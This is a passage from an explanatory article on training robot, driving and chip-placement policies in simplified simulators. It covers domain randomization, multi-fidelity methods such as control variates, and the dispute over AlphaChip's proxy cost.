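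The simulated tests used another controller, which tracks commands better but is too slow for training. The switch might have unfairly disadvantaged the full-physics policies, so the team repeated the tests with the controller used in training. Policies trained with simple motion still did better, for instance by 68.9% to 45.4% for AlienGo policies trained in Habitat. The one exception was the A1 policy trained with simple motion in iGibson, the same combination that had produced the 62.1% result.

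The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a little fidelity back. The team commanded a real Spot to move at random velocities in an empty room, for one second at a time, and recorded the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. They collected 6,000 samples with one direction commanded at a time and another 6,000 with all directions at once. The errors averaged almost zero, and in the second set their standard deviation was about 5 centimetres per second forwards and 6.5 sideways. During training, the simulator then added a random error of the measured size to every command. This takes almost no computation, and it raised path efficiency on the real robot from about 83% to 88% or 89%, depending on the sample set, probably because a policy trained with inexact movement leaves more room around the furniture.

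The approach depends on the robot already having a good walking controller. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator that doesn't model legs can't teach a robot to walk, and that detailed simulators remain essential for tasks such as handling objects with fingers. Their real-world evidence is also limited to one robot on five routes in one lobby.

### Close to the goal

A soccer robot also has a walking controller, but the robot has to touch the ball. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes the team that won a division of the 2024 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. The team's small humanoid NAO robots won seven of their eight games and outscored their opponents 39 to 7.

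The team used two simulators. In AbstractSim, which they wrote themselves, robots are sliding rectangles and the ball follows simple equations of motion. SimRobot models the robots' bodies and the physics of contact, but using it to train a single robot on the whole field would have taken weeks. The team therefore divided the game into four behaviours. They trained positioning, midfield play and duels for the ball in AbstractSim. They trained the fourth, scoring from close to the goal, in SimRobot, and only on that small part of the field.

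To find out whether the detail was worth it, they trained the scoring behaviour in each simulator until it converged, then tested both versions in SimRobot and on real robots.

| Opponents | Trained in | Goals in SimRobot | Goals on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | AbstractSim | 77 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Goalkeeper | SimRobot | 62 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | AbstractSim | 62 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
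| Goalkeeper and defender | SimRobot | 60 of 100 | 9 of 10 |

With a defender present, the two policies performed about equally well in simulation, but on real robots the one trained in the detailed simulator scored more than twice as often. With only ten trials per policy, a difference this large would turn up roughly one time in twenty even if the policies were equally good. The result with only a goalkeeper is weaker evidence in the same direction.

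Because both policies had converged, AbstractSim's speed no longer gave it much of an advantage, and its bias decided the outcome. The policy trained in SimRobot had learned to bump the ball towards the goal with small sideways steps, which worked better than kicking. This technique depends on the contact between foot and ball, which AbstractSim hardly models. In Truong and colleagues' task, by contrast, a good run involves contact only with the floor, which the walking controller handles.

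The soccer team also noticed that the policy for duels, trained in AbstractSim, walked slowly when far from the ball and kicked imprecisely. They fixed this without a better simulator by training another policy in AbstractSim for midfield play. This policy only chooses the angle of the kick and leaves the walking and kicking to a skill that an earlier team had refined on real robots. A crude simulator can be enough if a reliable controller handles what the simulator leaves out.

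### Driving among rectangles

Driving, like navigation, suits a simplified simulator because doing it well means avoiding contact. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Gigaflow does not simulate cameras, engines or tyres. Each vehicle is a rectangle that follows a few equations for speed and steering, updated every 0.3 seconds during training. The agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. The simulator detects collisions but does not simulate what happens to the cars afterwards.

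All the road users in Gigaflow run on copies of the same policy, an arrangement called self-play, so the traffic improves as the policy improves. They differ in size and in how their rewards are weighted, so some are cautious and others readily run red lights.

A machine with eight graphics processors simulated 4.4 billion steps per hour, equivalent to 42 years of driving. A full training run took just under ten days and covered over a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

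In one of their tests, stationary vehicles blocked several lanes of a road, and the cars had to merge into the remaining lane. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through reliably. A simulator a hundred times slower would have reached only about 10 billion steps in the same ten days.

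The finished policy beat the best specialised systems of the time on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. CARLA has more complex vehicle dynamics than Gigaflow, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes recorded from real traffic. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios the policy had 187 collisions, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of them. But all three benchmarks are simulations, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the policy works on real roads. The policy also drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but this was in Gigaflow itself, with every driver set to be careful.

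*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), an attempt to repeat the work, shows how much depends on the few physical details that remain. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On CARLA's routes, these policies had driving scores between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's were above 90. Their neural networks were also a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 or 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500, so the shortfall can't be attributed to any single cause.

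In early runs, their cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because nothing in the simulator made them skid, so the team added a limit on friction. They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so the policy could not predict exactly how the car would respond. Without these factors, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The simulator marked each red light with a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane to get around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently.

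A real car has to work from camera images, and realistic images are slow to produce. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compromised by building Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It runs at about 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor. Even at that speed, reinforcement learning with a large vision network would have taken too much computation, so the team first trained a small policy that receives positions directly, as in Gigaflow, and then trained the vision network to imitate it. Finally, they adapted only the part of the network that processes images, using matching pairs of real and simplified pictures.

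Rowe and colleagues tested their policy in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. It averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on recorded human driving and 38.1 for a version of that network with additional simulated data. But it did worse on the most extreme scenarios, scoring 21.6 compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human driving.

Real deployment is still uncommon. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most driving policies trained in simulation rely on inputs that a real car doesn't have and produce actions suited to the simulator's version of a car. Self-play also leaves out human drivers, a problem that more accurate tyre physics would not fix. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that policies trained only against copies of themselves can develop conventions that work well among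 themselves but are incompatible with people.

### Domain randomization

The hidden steering factors in the Tartu simulator are an example of domain randomization, which deals with a simulator's errors by varying them. It works like this:

1. The developer lists the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, mass, motor strength or sensor delay, and chooses a range for each.
2. For each episode, the simulator draws a random value from every range.
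3. The agent attempts the task in that version of the world, usually without access to the values.
4. Training combines episodes from many versions, and so favours actions that work well across all of them.

In the notation of *Physical AI* (2026), slightly simplified, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average over ξ of J(π; ξ)

where ξ is one set of drawn values and J is again the policy's average return. Ordinary training uses a single ξ, the developer's best guess. With randomization, no single version has to be right, as long as reality resembles something within the ranges.

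Randomization also makes exploits harder, because a trick that works only at one exact value of friction earns little reward on average. But it doesn't protect against an error that all versions of the simulator share. The drivers in Tartu, for example, could go around the red-light line whatever the friction was.

The method can work even when no individual version of the simulation looks realistic. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector in 2017 using only synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Two years later, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using a variant of the method that automatically widens the randomization ranges as the policy improves.

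The price is caution. Suppose a car has to take a bend with a radius r of 10 metres. The fastest it can go without skidding is

v = √(μgr)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the road's real friction is 1.0, the limit is 9.9 metres per second. A policy trained with friction anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3, the range used for Tartu, can't tell which value applies. If skidding is costly enough, it will choose a speed that is safe at 0.7, which is 8.3 metres per second, and lose 16% of its speed on a road that never required it. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, it would lose only 5%. A policy with a memory can do better by noticing how the car responds and adjusting, but it has to spend some time finding out.

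A range that is too narrow can be just as bad. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths for a walking humanoid. The robot's forward speed typically differed from the commanded speed by 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The width made little difference to sideways movement and turning.

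Developers also have to choose what to vary, and the right choice depends on the task. For robot arms that work from camera images, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying the camera's position and the table's height helped much more than varying the background or the lighting. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from randomizing how strongly the motors respond, although a similar change had been crucial for the cars in Tartu. In simulation, the bicycle's policies performed about equally well with and without any randomization.

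A common recommendation is to measure the real system first and randomize only what is still uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this for tasks that need precision. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It points out that the known guarantee for uniform ranges gets worse faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, partly because uniform sampling ignores any data from the real system. Truong and colleagues took the measure-first approach on a small scale in their noise model, measuring Spot's errors and then randomizing by that amount.

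Measurement isn't always possible, because a developer may not know which floor a robot will walk on or which of a thousand robots will run the policy. In that case, it is reasonable to give up some speed to keep the robot from falling over.

### Thousands of robots on one processor

Randomization also slows learning, because the agent has to learn to handle many simulated worlds instead of one. Randomization became much more practical once simulators could run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors.

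Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in about 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The simulator included rough ground and all the robots' joints. It varied friction, mass, the delay before an action took effect and the response of the motors, and applied a push to the robots every few seconds. They also trained the G1 to copy recorded human movements, using four larger processors and 16,384 simulated robots. The real G1 then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes, lifted boxes and pushed objects. The team presents these as demonstrations and gives no success rates for the real robots.

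Hardware accounted for only part of the improvement. The most widely used training algorithm discards its data after each update, while Seo and colleagues used algorithms that keep data and reuse it. They also cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, where earlier projects often had more than twenty. *FastDSAC* (2026), which presents a related method, attributes its results on a real G1 to a combination of the new algorithm and a mature randomization pipeline taken from earlier work.

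These robots had to learn to walk, so the simulation had to include their legs. The speed came from running many copies of a fairly detailed simulation in parallel. This weakens one of the 2022 arguments by Truong and colleagues, who ran 64 simulations at once and got a tenth as much experience when they used full physics. With thousands running in parallel, the penalty for simulating legs might be much smaller today, although a navigating robot also needs camera images, which take time to produce. Their other argument still holds, because a graphics processor speeds up the simulation without correcting a wrong walking controller.

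Fast training can also lead to better simulators. Developers usually discover a simulator's errors by trying a policy on the real robot, then correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues point out that this cycle repeats until the robot is reliable. If each round of training takes 15 minutes instead of a day, developers can find and fix many more errors in a week.

### When contact is the task

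Physical detail matters most when a robot has to fit parts together. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push pegs into holes with 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres of clearance on each side. Their physics simulator, MuJoCo, normally treats every object as convex, meaning it has no hollows. An object with a hole therefore has to be built from several convex pieces. Programs that automate this allow errors larger than the gap around the peg, so some of the wall ends up inside the hole.

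The team dropped a perfectly centred peg from one millimetre above simulated holes built in different ways. With the default settings of each existing method, the peg jammed or came to rest on the rim. An agent could practise in such a simulator for years without learning to insert the peg, because the peg doesn't fit the simulated hole.

Bronars and colleagues wrote a program that starts from the outline of the hole and cuts the material around it into exact convex pieces, so the peg drops in cleanly. On an ordinary processor, their method was about ten times faster than MuJoCo's own technique for hollow shapes, and at least as accurate. Greater fidelity did not slow the simulation in this case, because the older methods used computation on a poor description of a simple shape. The team could run 12,288 simulated worlds in parallel, each with a different peg and hole.

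The simulation combined exact geometry with simple sensing. The policy has no camera or force sensor and uses only the positions and movements of the arm's joints. It presses the peg against the surface and slides it around until it drops into the hole. In simulation, these blind policies handled unfamiliar shapes better than policies with a camera, although they could be slower. On a real arm, with no further training, the policy succeeded in 173 of 237 trials (73%). It had been nearly perfect on familiar shapes in simulation, so a considerable sim-to-real gap remained even with exact geometry.

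Two smaller experiments also suggest that contact is important. *ConCent* (2026) reports 80% success over 20 attempts at a shape-sorting task. It concludes that success depended on reproducing the contact around the hole, based on trials with parts of the method removed. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), robots given more detailed contact information generally inserted pegs more reliably, with ten trials for each combination of shape and method.

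The tightest fit is in *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies entirely in simulation and used them on real parts with a nominal clearance of 0.02 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair. A single policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks it had never practised. It had an easier start than the blind policy, because a person had guided the arm to the hole beforehand to record the hole's approximate position. Ma and colleagues simulated contact in detail but used a simple form of touch sensing. Some tactile sensors photograph the deformation of a soft fingertip, which is difficult to simulate. Theirs gives the policy only three numbers, the force on the fingertip in each direction, which the team smoothed before use.

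## How can fast and slow simulators be used together?

The RoboCup team trained three behaviours in a crude simulator and a fourth in a detailed one. Developers can also combine the two on a single task, so that the agent gets most of its practice in the fast simulator and uses the slow one, or the real system, only for what the fast one models inaccurately. Researchers call these methods multi-fidelity.

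### Moving up and down a chain

Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, taught a small radio-controlled car to lap an indoor track. They used three environments, ordered from least to most resource-intensive: a simulator that assumes the car follows every requested path exactly, a simulator with basic dynamics, including wheel slip, and the car itself.

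At each level, the agent learns a model of the rewards and transitions, and keeps track of which actions it has tried often enough to predict their results. It also estimates a Q-value for every action in every state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action and does as well as possible afterwards. Learning then works like this:

1. The agent starts in the cheapest simulator and gives every untried action the highest value any action could have. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, so this optimism makes it explore.
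2. It moves up a level after a fixed number of steps in a row in which it met nothing unfamiliar. By then it has very probably found the best policy for that level.
3. At the new level, it gives each untried action the Q-value from the level below, plus a margin β. Actions that did badly below start with low estimates, so the agent tries them only if everything better disappoints.
4. It copies what it learns about rewards and transitions into its models of the cheaper levels.
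5. If it is about to take an action that it has not explored enough one level down, and it has learned something new since it last moved up, it goes back down and practises there first.

The number of steps in rule 2 depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 134 steps.

This method lets the agent move back down the chain, unlike earlier methods, which passed values up it once. Suppose the best plan in simulation has tight turns that make the real car spin out. An agent that can only move up has to look for an alternative on the real car, whereas Cutler and colleagues' agent adds the spin to its model of the simulator and looks for the next-best plan there.

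A small example shows how a chain of simulators can reduce the number of real trials. An agent must choose among five actions and needs 20 trials to learn each one's reward. In the fastest simulator, four actions give a reward of 0.8 and the fifth gives 0.1. Only two still give 0.8 in the middle simulator, and only one does in the real system. Learning in the real system alone takes 100 trials. With the chain, the agent discards one action in the fastest simulator and two more in the middle one, so it needs only 40 real trials to test the remaining two. In a second version, the two actions that look best in the middle simulator give poor rewards in the real system. An agent that can only move up the chain then needs 80 real trials, while one that can also move back down needs 60.

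In the simpler of the two car experiments, the agent chose one of 125 combinations of turning radius and speeds for a whole run. It found the best combination within 60 trials on the real car, while learning without simulators would have taken at least 250. It also needed fewer than half as many real trials as the method that only moves up in fidelity. In the other experiment, the agent chose a new radius and speed for each segment of the track and used 35% fewer real trials than that method. Both methods reached the same lap time, about 3.7 seconds. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

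Cutler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never tries an action at one level after showing it to be bad at a cheaper one. Every action it takes in the real system is either close to the best or leads to something it still has to learn there. The total number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. All of this depends on the assumption that no simulator undervalues an action by more than the margin:

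Q_above(s, a) − Q_below(s, a) ≤ β, for every state s and action a

An overoptimistic simulator makes the agent waste some trials at the next level, but a pessimistic one can mislead it permanently. If the simulated car skids on a bend that the real one could take at speed, the agent may rule out that speed and never discover the mistake. A larger β protects against this, but the agent then rules out fewer actions. Cutler and colleagues argue that simple simulators tend to be optimistic because they assume that actions work perfectly. Their car simulator is optimistic, but the peg simulation in the previous section was pessimistic, because some of its holes were too tight for any peg.

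The method also relies on counting how often the agent has tried each action, which is practical with a coarse table of speeds and positions but much harder with a neural network that works from camera images.

### Cancelling the cheap simulator's bias

*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) presents multi-fidelity policy gradients, a method that uses both the fast and slow simulators in every training update. The fast simulator doesn't have to be optimistic, or even roughly accurate.

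A policy gradient is an estimate of which small change to the policy would raise its average return the most. The algorithm computes it from a batch of rollouts. If the batch is small, luck strongly affects the estimate, and the policy may change in the wrong direction. The estimate's variance, which measures this noise, halves when the number of rollouts doubles.

The remedy is an old statistical technique called a control variate, which is easiest to follow for a plain average return. Suppose one rollout on the real robot scores 70. The developer repeats it in the fast simulator, with the same starting position and random choices, and it scores 95. Thousands of other rollouts in that simulator average 80. The repeat scored 15 points above average, so those random choices were probably lucky, and the real score of 70 is probably above the robot's average too. The developer therefore lowers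 it by, say, 0.9 × 15, to 56.5. If the simulator scored every rollout another 20 points too high, the 95 and 80 would become 115 and 100, but the difference between them, and therefore the correction, would be the same.

In general, let X_h be the result of a costly rollout, X_l the result of its cheap partner and μ_l the average result in the cheap simulator. The corrected result is

Z = X_h + c(X_l − μ_l)

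for some constant c. The average of X_l is μ_l, so the term in brackets averages zero and Z has the same average as X_h. The cheap simulator's bias has cancelled out, whatever its size. The variance of Z is

Var(Z) = Var(X_h) + c² Var(X_l) + 2c Cov(X_h, X_l)

This is a quadratic in c, and it is smallest at c = −Cov(X_h, X_l)/Var(X_l). Substituting that value gives

Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²) Var(X_h)

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 1 − 0.81 = 19% of its original value, which is as good as having about five times as many costly rollouts. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 75%. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) had already derived the same reduction for estimating the value of individual actions.

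In practice the developer has to estimate μ_l, which adds some noise back. With 100 extra fast rollouts for every slow one, the 19% rises to about 20%. With only one extra fast rollout for every slow one, and the same c, the noise reduction disappears entirely.

To train a policy, Liu and colleagues replace the return with the quantity that REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, uses for each rollout:

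X = (1/T) × sum over steps of [G_t × log π(a_t | s_t)]

T is the number of steps, G_t is the discounted reward from step t onwards and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient of X, averaged over rollouts, is the policy gradient. The variance formula applies to X itself, so it is only a guide to how much steadier the gradient becomes.

### How to pair two rollouts

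The correlation comes from the pairing. The policy does not choose an action directly but produces an average and a spread, and a random number then determines the action:

action = average + spread × random number

Liu and colleagues draw a list of random numbers and use it to sample actions for a rollout in the high-fidelity environment. They then reset the low-fidelity simulator to the same starting state and reuse the list. The actions won't be identical, because the two rollouts gradually reach different states, but a list that produces an unusually high return in one tends to do so in the other. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2025), Liu, Neary and colleagues also tried separate random numbers for the two rollouts, and training was significantly worse on both tasks they tested.

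The developer must therefore be able to start the fast simulator from any chosen state. The team left Ant, a standard task with a four-legged robot, out of their tests because they could not reliably reset the robot's contact forces.

### When the cheap simulator is badly wrong

The main tests used three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The low-fidelity simulator had normal gravity and friction. The high-fidelity environment was also simulated, with either gravity or friction multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 5. Each update could use only 100 high-fidelity steps but up to 100 times as many low-fidelity ones. The team repeated each of the 15 settings 20 times.

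Multi-fidelity policy gradients beat training on high-fidelity data alone in all eight settings for the hopper and the walker with factors from 0.5 to 2. None of the alternatives did so consistently. Two of them, DARC and PAR, adjust the low-fidelity simulator's rewards to penalise unrealistic transitions and then train directly on its data. They sometimes gained more, but DARC and training only on low-fidelity data each ended with less than half the performance of high-fidelity data alone in five of the 15 settings. Multi-fidelity policy gradients and PAR each did so once, although PAR needed separate tuning for each robot.

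For the half-cheetah, data from the low-fidelity simulator tended to hurt performance, and the new method did about as well as it would have without that data. For the hopper at five times normal gravity, the correlation dropped almost to zero and the benefit disappeared.

In the most extreme test, the fast simulator's reward was the exact negative of the slow simulator's. A hopper trained only on the fast simulator's data learned to end each attempt as quickly as possible. Combining those data with a few rollouts from the slow simulator still produced a much better policy than the slow rollouts did alone. This is because the formula contains ρ², which makes a correlation of −0.9 as useful as one of 0.9. A fast simulator can therefore reduce the noise in a few slow rollouts even if it is useless for training a policy directly.

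The method helps little when data from the slow simulator are plentiful. With more than 500 slow-simulator steps per update, it was mostly no better than using those steps alone.

### On a real robot arm

*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to PPO, the standard algorithm for training robots in parallel simulation. An earlier attempt simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO and sometimes did worse than ordinary PPO. Over a long rollout, the two trajectories in a pair diverge, which weakens their correlation. With few pairs, the estimate of c can also be so poor that the correction adds noise. In some updates of a humanoid walking task, the correction increased the variance more than a thousandfold.

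The new version regularly resets the paired fast rollout to the state the slow rollout has reached. It also checks that the correlation is distinguishable from zero and that the correction lowers the variance. If either check fails, it sets c to zero and learns from the slow simulator's data alone. The resets keep the correlation high but may introduce some bias. The paired fast rollouts restart from states in the slow simulator, while the other fast rollouts run freely, so the average of X_l may no longer equal μ_l.

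A test of this method used a Franka robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The simulator gives the exact position of the cube, but the real camera loses sight of it in about 69% of steps, as the gripper closes in. A policy that was nearly perfect in simulation succeeded in 40% of real attempts. The policy was then trained for 80 updates with four real attempts each. Ordinary PPO, using only the real attempts, reached 55%, and the multi-fidelity version reached 91.7%. Its three training runs ended between 90% and 95%, compared with 30% to 70% for ordinary PPO. The size of the gain is a little surprising, because the correlation over whole attempts was about 0.6, which by the formula removes only 36% of the variance, and three runs are too few to be sure of the gain.

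They also worked out how to divide a budget when cheap rollouts are not free. If a costly rollout costs k times as much as a cheap one, the best number of cheap rollouts per costly one is

√(k ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

or 1, if that is larger. With k = 10 and a correlation of 0.9, this gives about 6.5. For the same total spending, the variance then falls to about 52% of what costly rollouts alone would give, a good deal less impressive than 19%. If the cheap simulator is 1,000 times cheaper, the figure is about 22%. With k = 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives just under 1, which means that the cheap simulator isn't worth using.

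In simulated walking tests, the fixed-ratio version of the method beat training on slow-simulator data alone in 14 of 16 settings and was never clearly worse. But for the four-legged ANYmal D robot, policies trained only in the fast simulator already worked well in the slow one, and methods that trained directly on the fast simulator's data gained more. The cautious method is safer for a developer who does not know how good the fast simulator is.

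### Simpler combinations

The most obvious scheme is to train in the fast simulator first and finish on the real system. DreamGym, described in the next section, does this for software agents by starting them on synthetic experience. The scheme needs no paired rollouts or resets, and the fast simulator's errors matter less as real practice accumulates. But the last stage has only scarce, noisy data to learn from. The ordinary PPO run on the Franka arm followed this scheme, and 320 real attempts raised its success rate by only 15 percentage points.

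Developers can also use the real data to calibrate the fast simulator, as the buildings team did. Cutler and colleagues estimated their simulated car's tyre constants from test drives. Calibration is worthwhile when many policies will use the same simulator, because it only has to be done once. But it can only adjust what the simulator already represents. Even after calibration, the simulated car behaved noticeably differently from the real one above about 2 metres per second, or when the wheels slipped a lot. Better predictions also don't guarantee better policies, as most of Singh's fine-tuned walking simulators showed.

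Developers who want one good design, rather than a policy that can handle a range of situations, can screen many candidates with a fast simulator and check only the highest-scoring ones with a slower, more accurate one. To see how accurate the fast simulator's scores need to be, suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose true quality and fast scores both follow a bell curve. The table gives the expected quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

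| Correlation between cheap score and true quality | Take the cheap score's favourite | Check its top 20 accurately and take the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Checking 20 candidates picked at random would give 1.9, and checking all 1,000 would give 3.2. A fast score with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore unreliable for picking the single best candidate but useful for choosing which ones to test accurately, since the developer can skip 98% of the accurate tests and lose only about a tenth of the benefit. The calculation assumes that nobody produced the candidates by optimising the fast score. If a search algorithm produced them that way, the correlation among the finalists may be much lower than among designs in general.

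### Testing in stages

Some teams run policies through a series of checks, and only those that pass one check go on to the next. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) did this for the Warthog, a wheeled ground robot that had to navigate among buildings.

They trained it in a simulator that models the robot's motion and surroundings but assumes the robot's exact position is always known. The second simulator adds all the software that runs on the real robot, including the programs that estimate its position. It exposes problems such as delayed messages between components, but that software usually can't run faster than real time, so the team used this simulator only for testing. Finally, they ran it on the robot itself.

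To avoid starting again after every failure, they divided the route into subtasks, each with its own policy and required success rate. If the overall success rate for three consecutive subtasks must be 95%, each needs about 98.3%, because 0.983³ ≈ 0.95. The team could then test each policy separately at every stage. When one subtask fell below its required rate on the real robot, they retrained only that policy, and the robot then completed the whole task consistently.

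The overall guarantee holds if every policy reaches its required success rate from every state in which its subtask can begin. A test can sample only some of those states, and passing it in simulation is little evidence against errors that the test simulator shares with the training simulator. The later stages are useful because they include what the first stage left out.

### Placing the parts of a chip

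Chip designers have relied for decades on scores that are quick to compute. A modern chip contains up to a few hundred large blocks called macros, many of them memories, and thousands to millions of tiny standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. To measure the power, timing and area that result from a placement, engineers must first place all the standard cells, build the network that distributes the clock signal, route every wire and let the software repair what it can. This can take hours, far too long for an algorithm that needs thousands of attempts.

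In 2021, a Google team published a method, later named AlphaChip, in which an agent places the macros one at a time. Its reward is the negative of a proxy cost, a quick estimate of the placement's quality. With the weights used in later tests, the cost is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength estimates the length of the connections, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. To compute these measures quickly, the program groups the standard cells into clusters, which in one public example reduces about 83,000 cells to 799 clusters. It also places macros on a coarse grid and ignores the exact point where each wire attaches to a block. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that these shortcuts save a lot of time without significantly reducing the quality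 of the feedback.

That finding concerns how accurately the program computes the proxy, not whether a low proxy cost leads to a good chip. The proxy has no term for timing. A signal has to arrive before the clock's next tick, so the chip's speed depends on its slowest paths. An algorithm can shorten the total wirelength considerably while lengthening the few wires that most affect speed.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* with ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits that they took through the entire design process. They compared six placement algorithms with the default one in OpenROAD, an open-source design tool. Many such algorithms minimise an estimate of the length of the wires attached to macros, which can be computed as soon as the macros are in place. This estimate correlated only weakly with the final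 wirelength, timing, power and area. A later estimate, made after the cells are in place, predicted the final wirelength very well, but the final wirelength itself correlated only weakly with timing.

Averaged over the benchmark, MaskPlace had by far the worst macro wirelength of the six algorithms but the best total timing. AutoDMP cut macro wirelength by 30% compared with OpenROAD, but its total timing violations were 54% larger. The rankings of all six algorithms on the two measures have a correlation of about −0.4. These results give no sign that shorter macro wires improve timing, though six algorithms are too few to show that they worsen it.

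For example, on a processor design called ariane133, AutoDMP produced the shortest wires and the lowest power and area, but its slowest signal missed the deadline by almost twice as much as with OpenROAD's placement. The design software had added fewer buffers, which are small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires. Using fewer buffers improved two of the final measures, power and area, but worsened the third, timing.

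### The dispute over AlphaChip's proxy

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that Google's proxy cost correlated poorly with the final results. Anna Goldie and other developers of AlphaChip replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They pointed out that Cheng and colleagues' figures showed a weak but positive correlation with every final measure except the area of the standard cells, which AlphaChip treats as a fixed limit and doesn't try to reduce. They objected that the study, without explanation, included only placements with proxy costs below 0.9. They also argued that the proxy's weights probably needed adjusting for the old 45-nanometre technology in the tests, and that the makers of AutoDMP had found that similar proxies correlated with final results.

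The objection about the cut-off is partly valid, because a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrow range. A proxy may still be useful for ruling out terrible placements even if it can't be used to separate good ones from very good ones. But a search algorithm mostly explores placements with low proxy costs, so accuracy matters most in that narrow range. The AutoDMP result is hard to reconcile with ChiPBench, where the same algorithm produced placements with short wires but poor timing, though the two studies used different circuits and tools.

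Cheng and colleagues revised their assessment in response to the criticism. They added tests with 7-nanometre technology, gave AlphaChip more computing power and twice the recommended training, and included the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024. Their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor design, in 45-nanometre technology show how far the proxy and the final measures can diverge. Total negative slack adds up the amounts by which signals miss their deadlines, so values closer to zero are better.

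| Placement by | Proxy cost | Power (mW) | Area of cells (mm²) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 4,512 | 1.939 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 4,569 | 1.944 | −1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 4,429 | 1.916 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 4,822 | 1.990 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 4,485 | 1.931 | −868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 4,470 | 1.920 | −322 |

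The placements with the best and worst proxy costs trade places when ranked by timing. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, and both versions of AlphaChip searched directly for a low proxy cost. They produced the three worst results for timing, power and area. The other three placements came from methods that didn't use this proxy. The pattern is less clear on other designs, but it is what one would expect if the algorithms had found the proxy's errors. The search also took a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues calculate that pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on this design, while the commercial tool used fewer than three.

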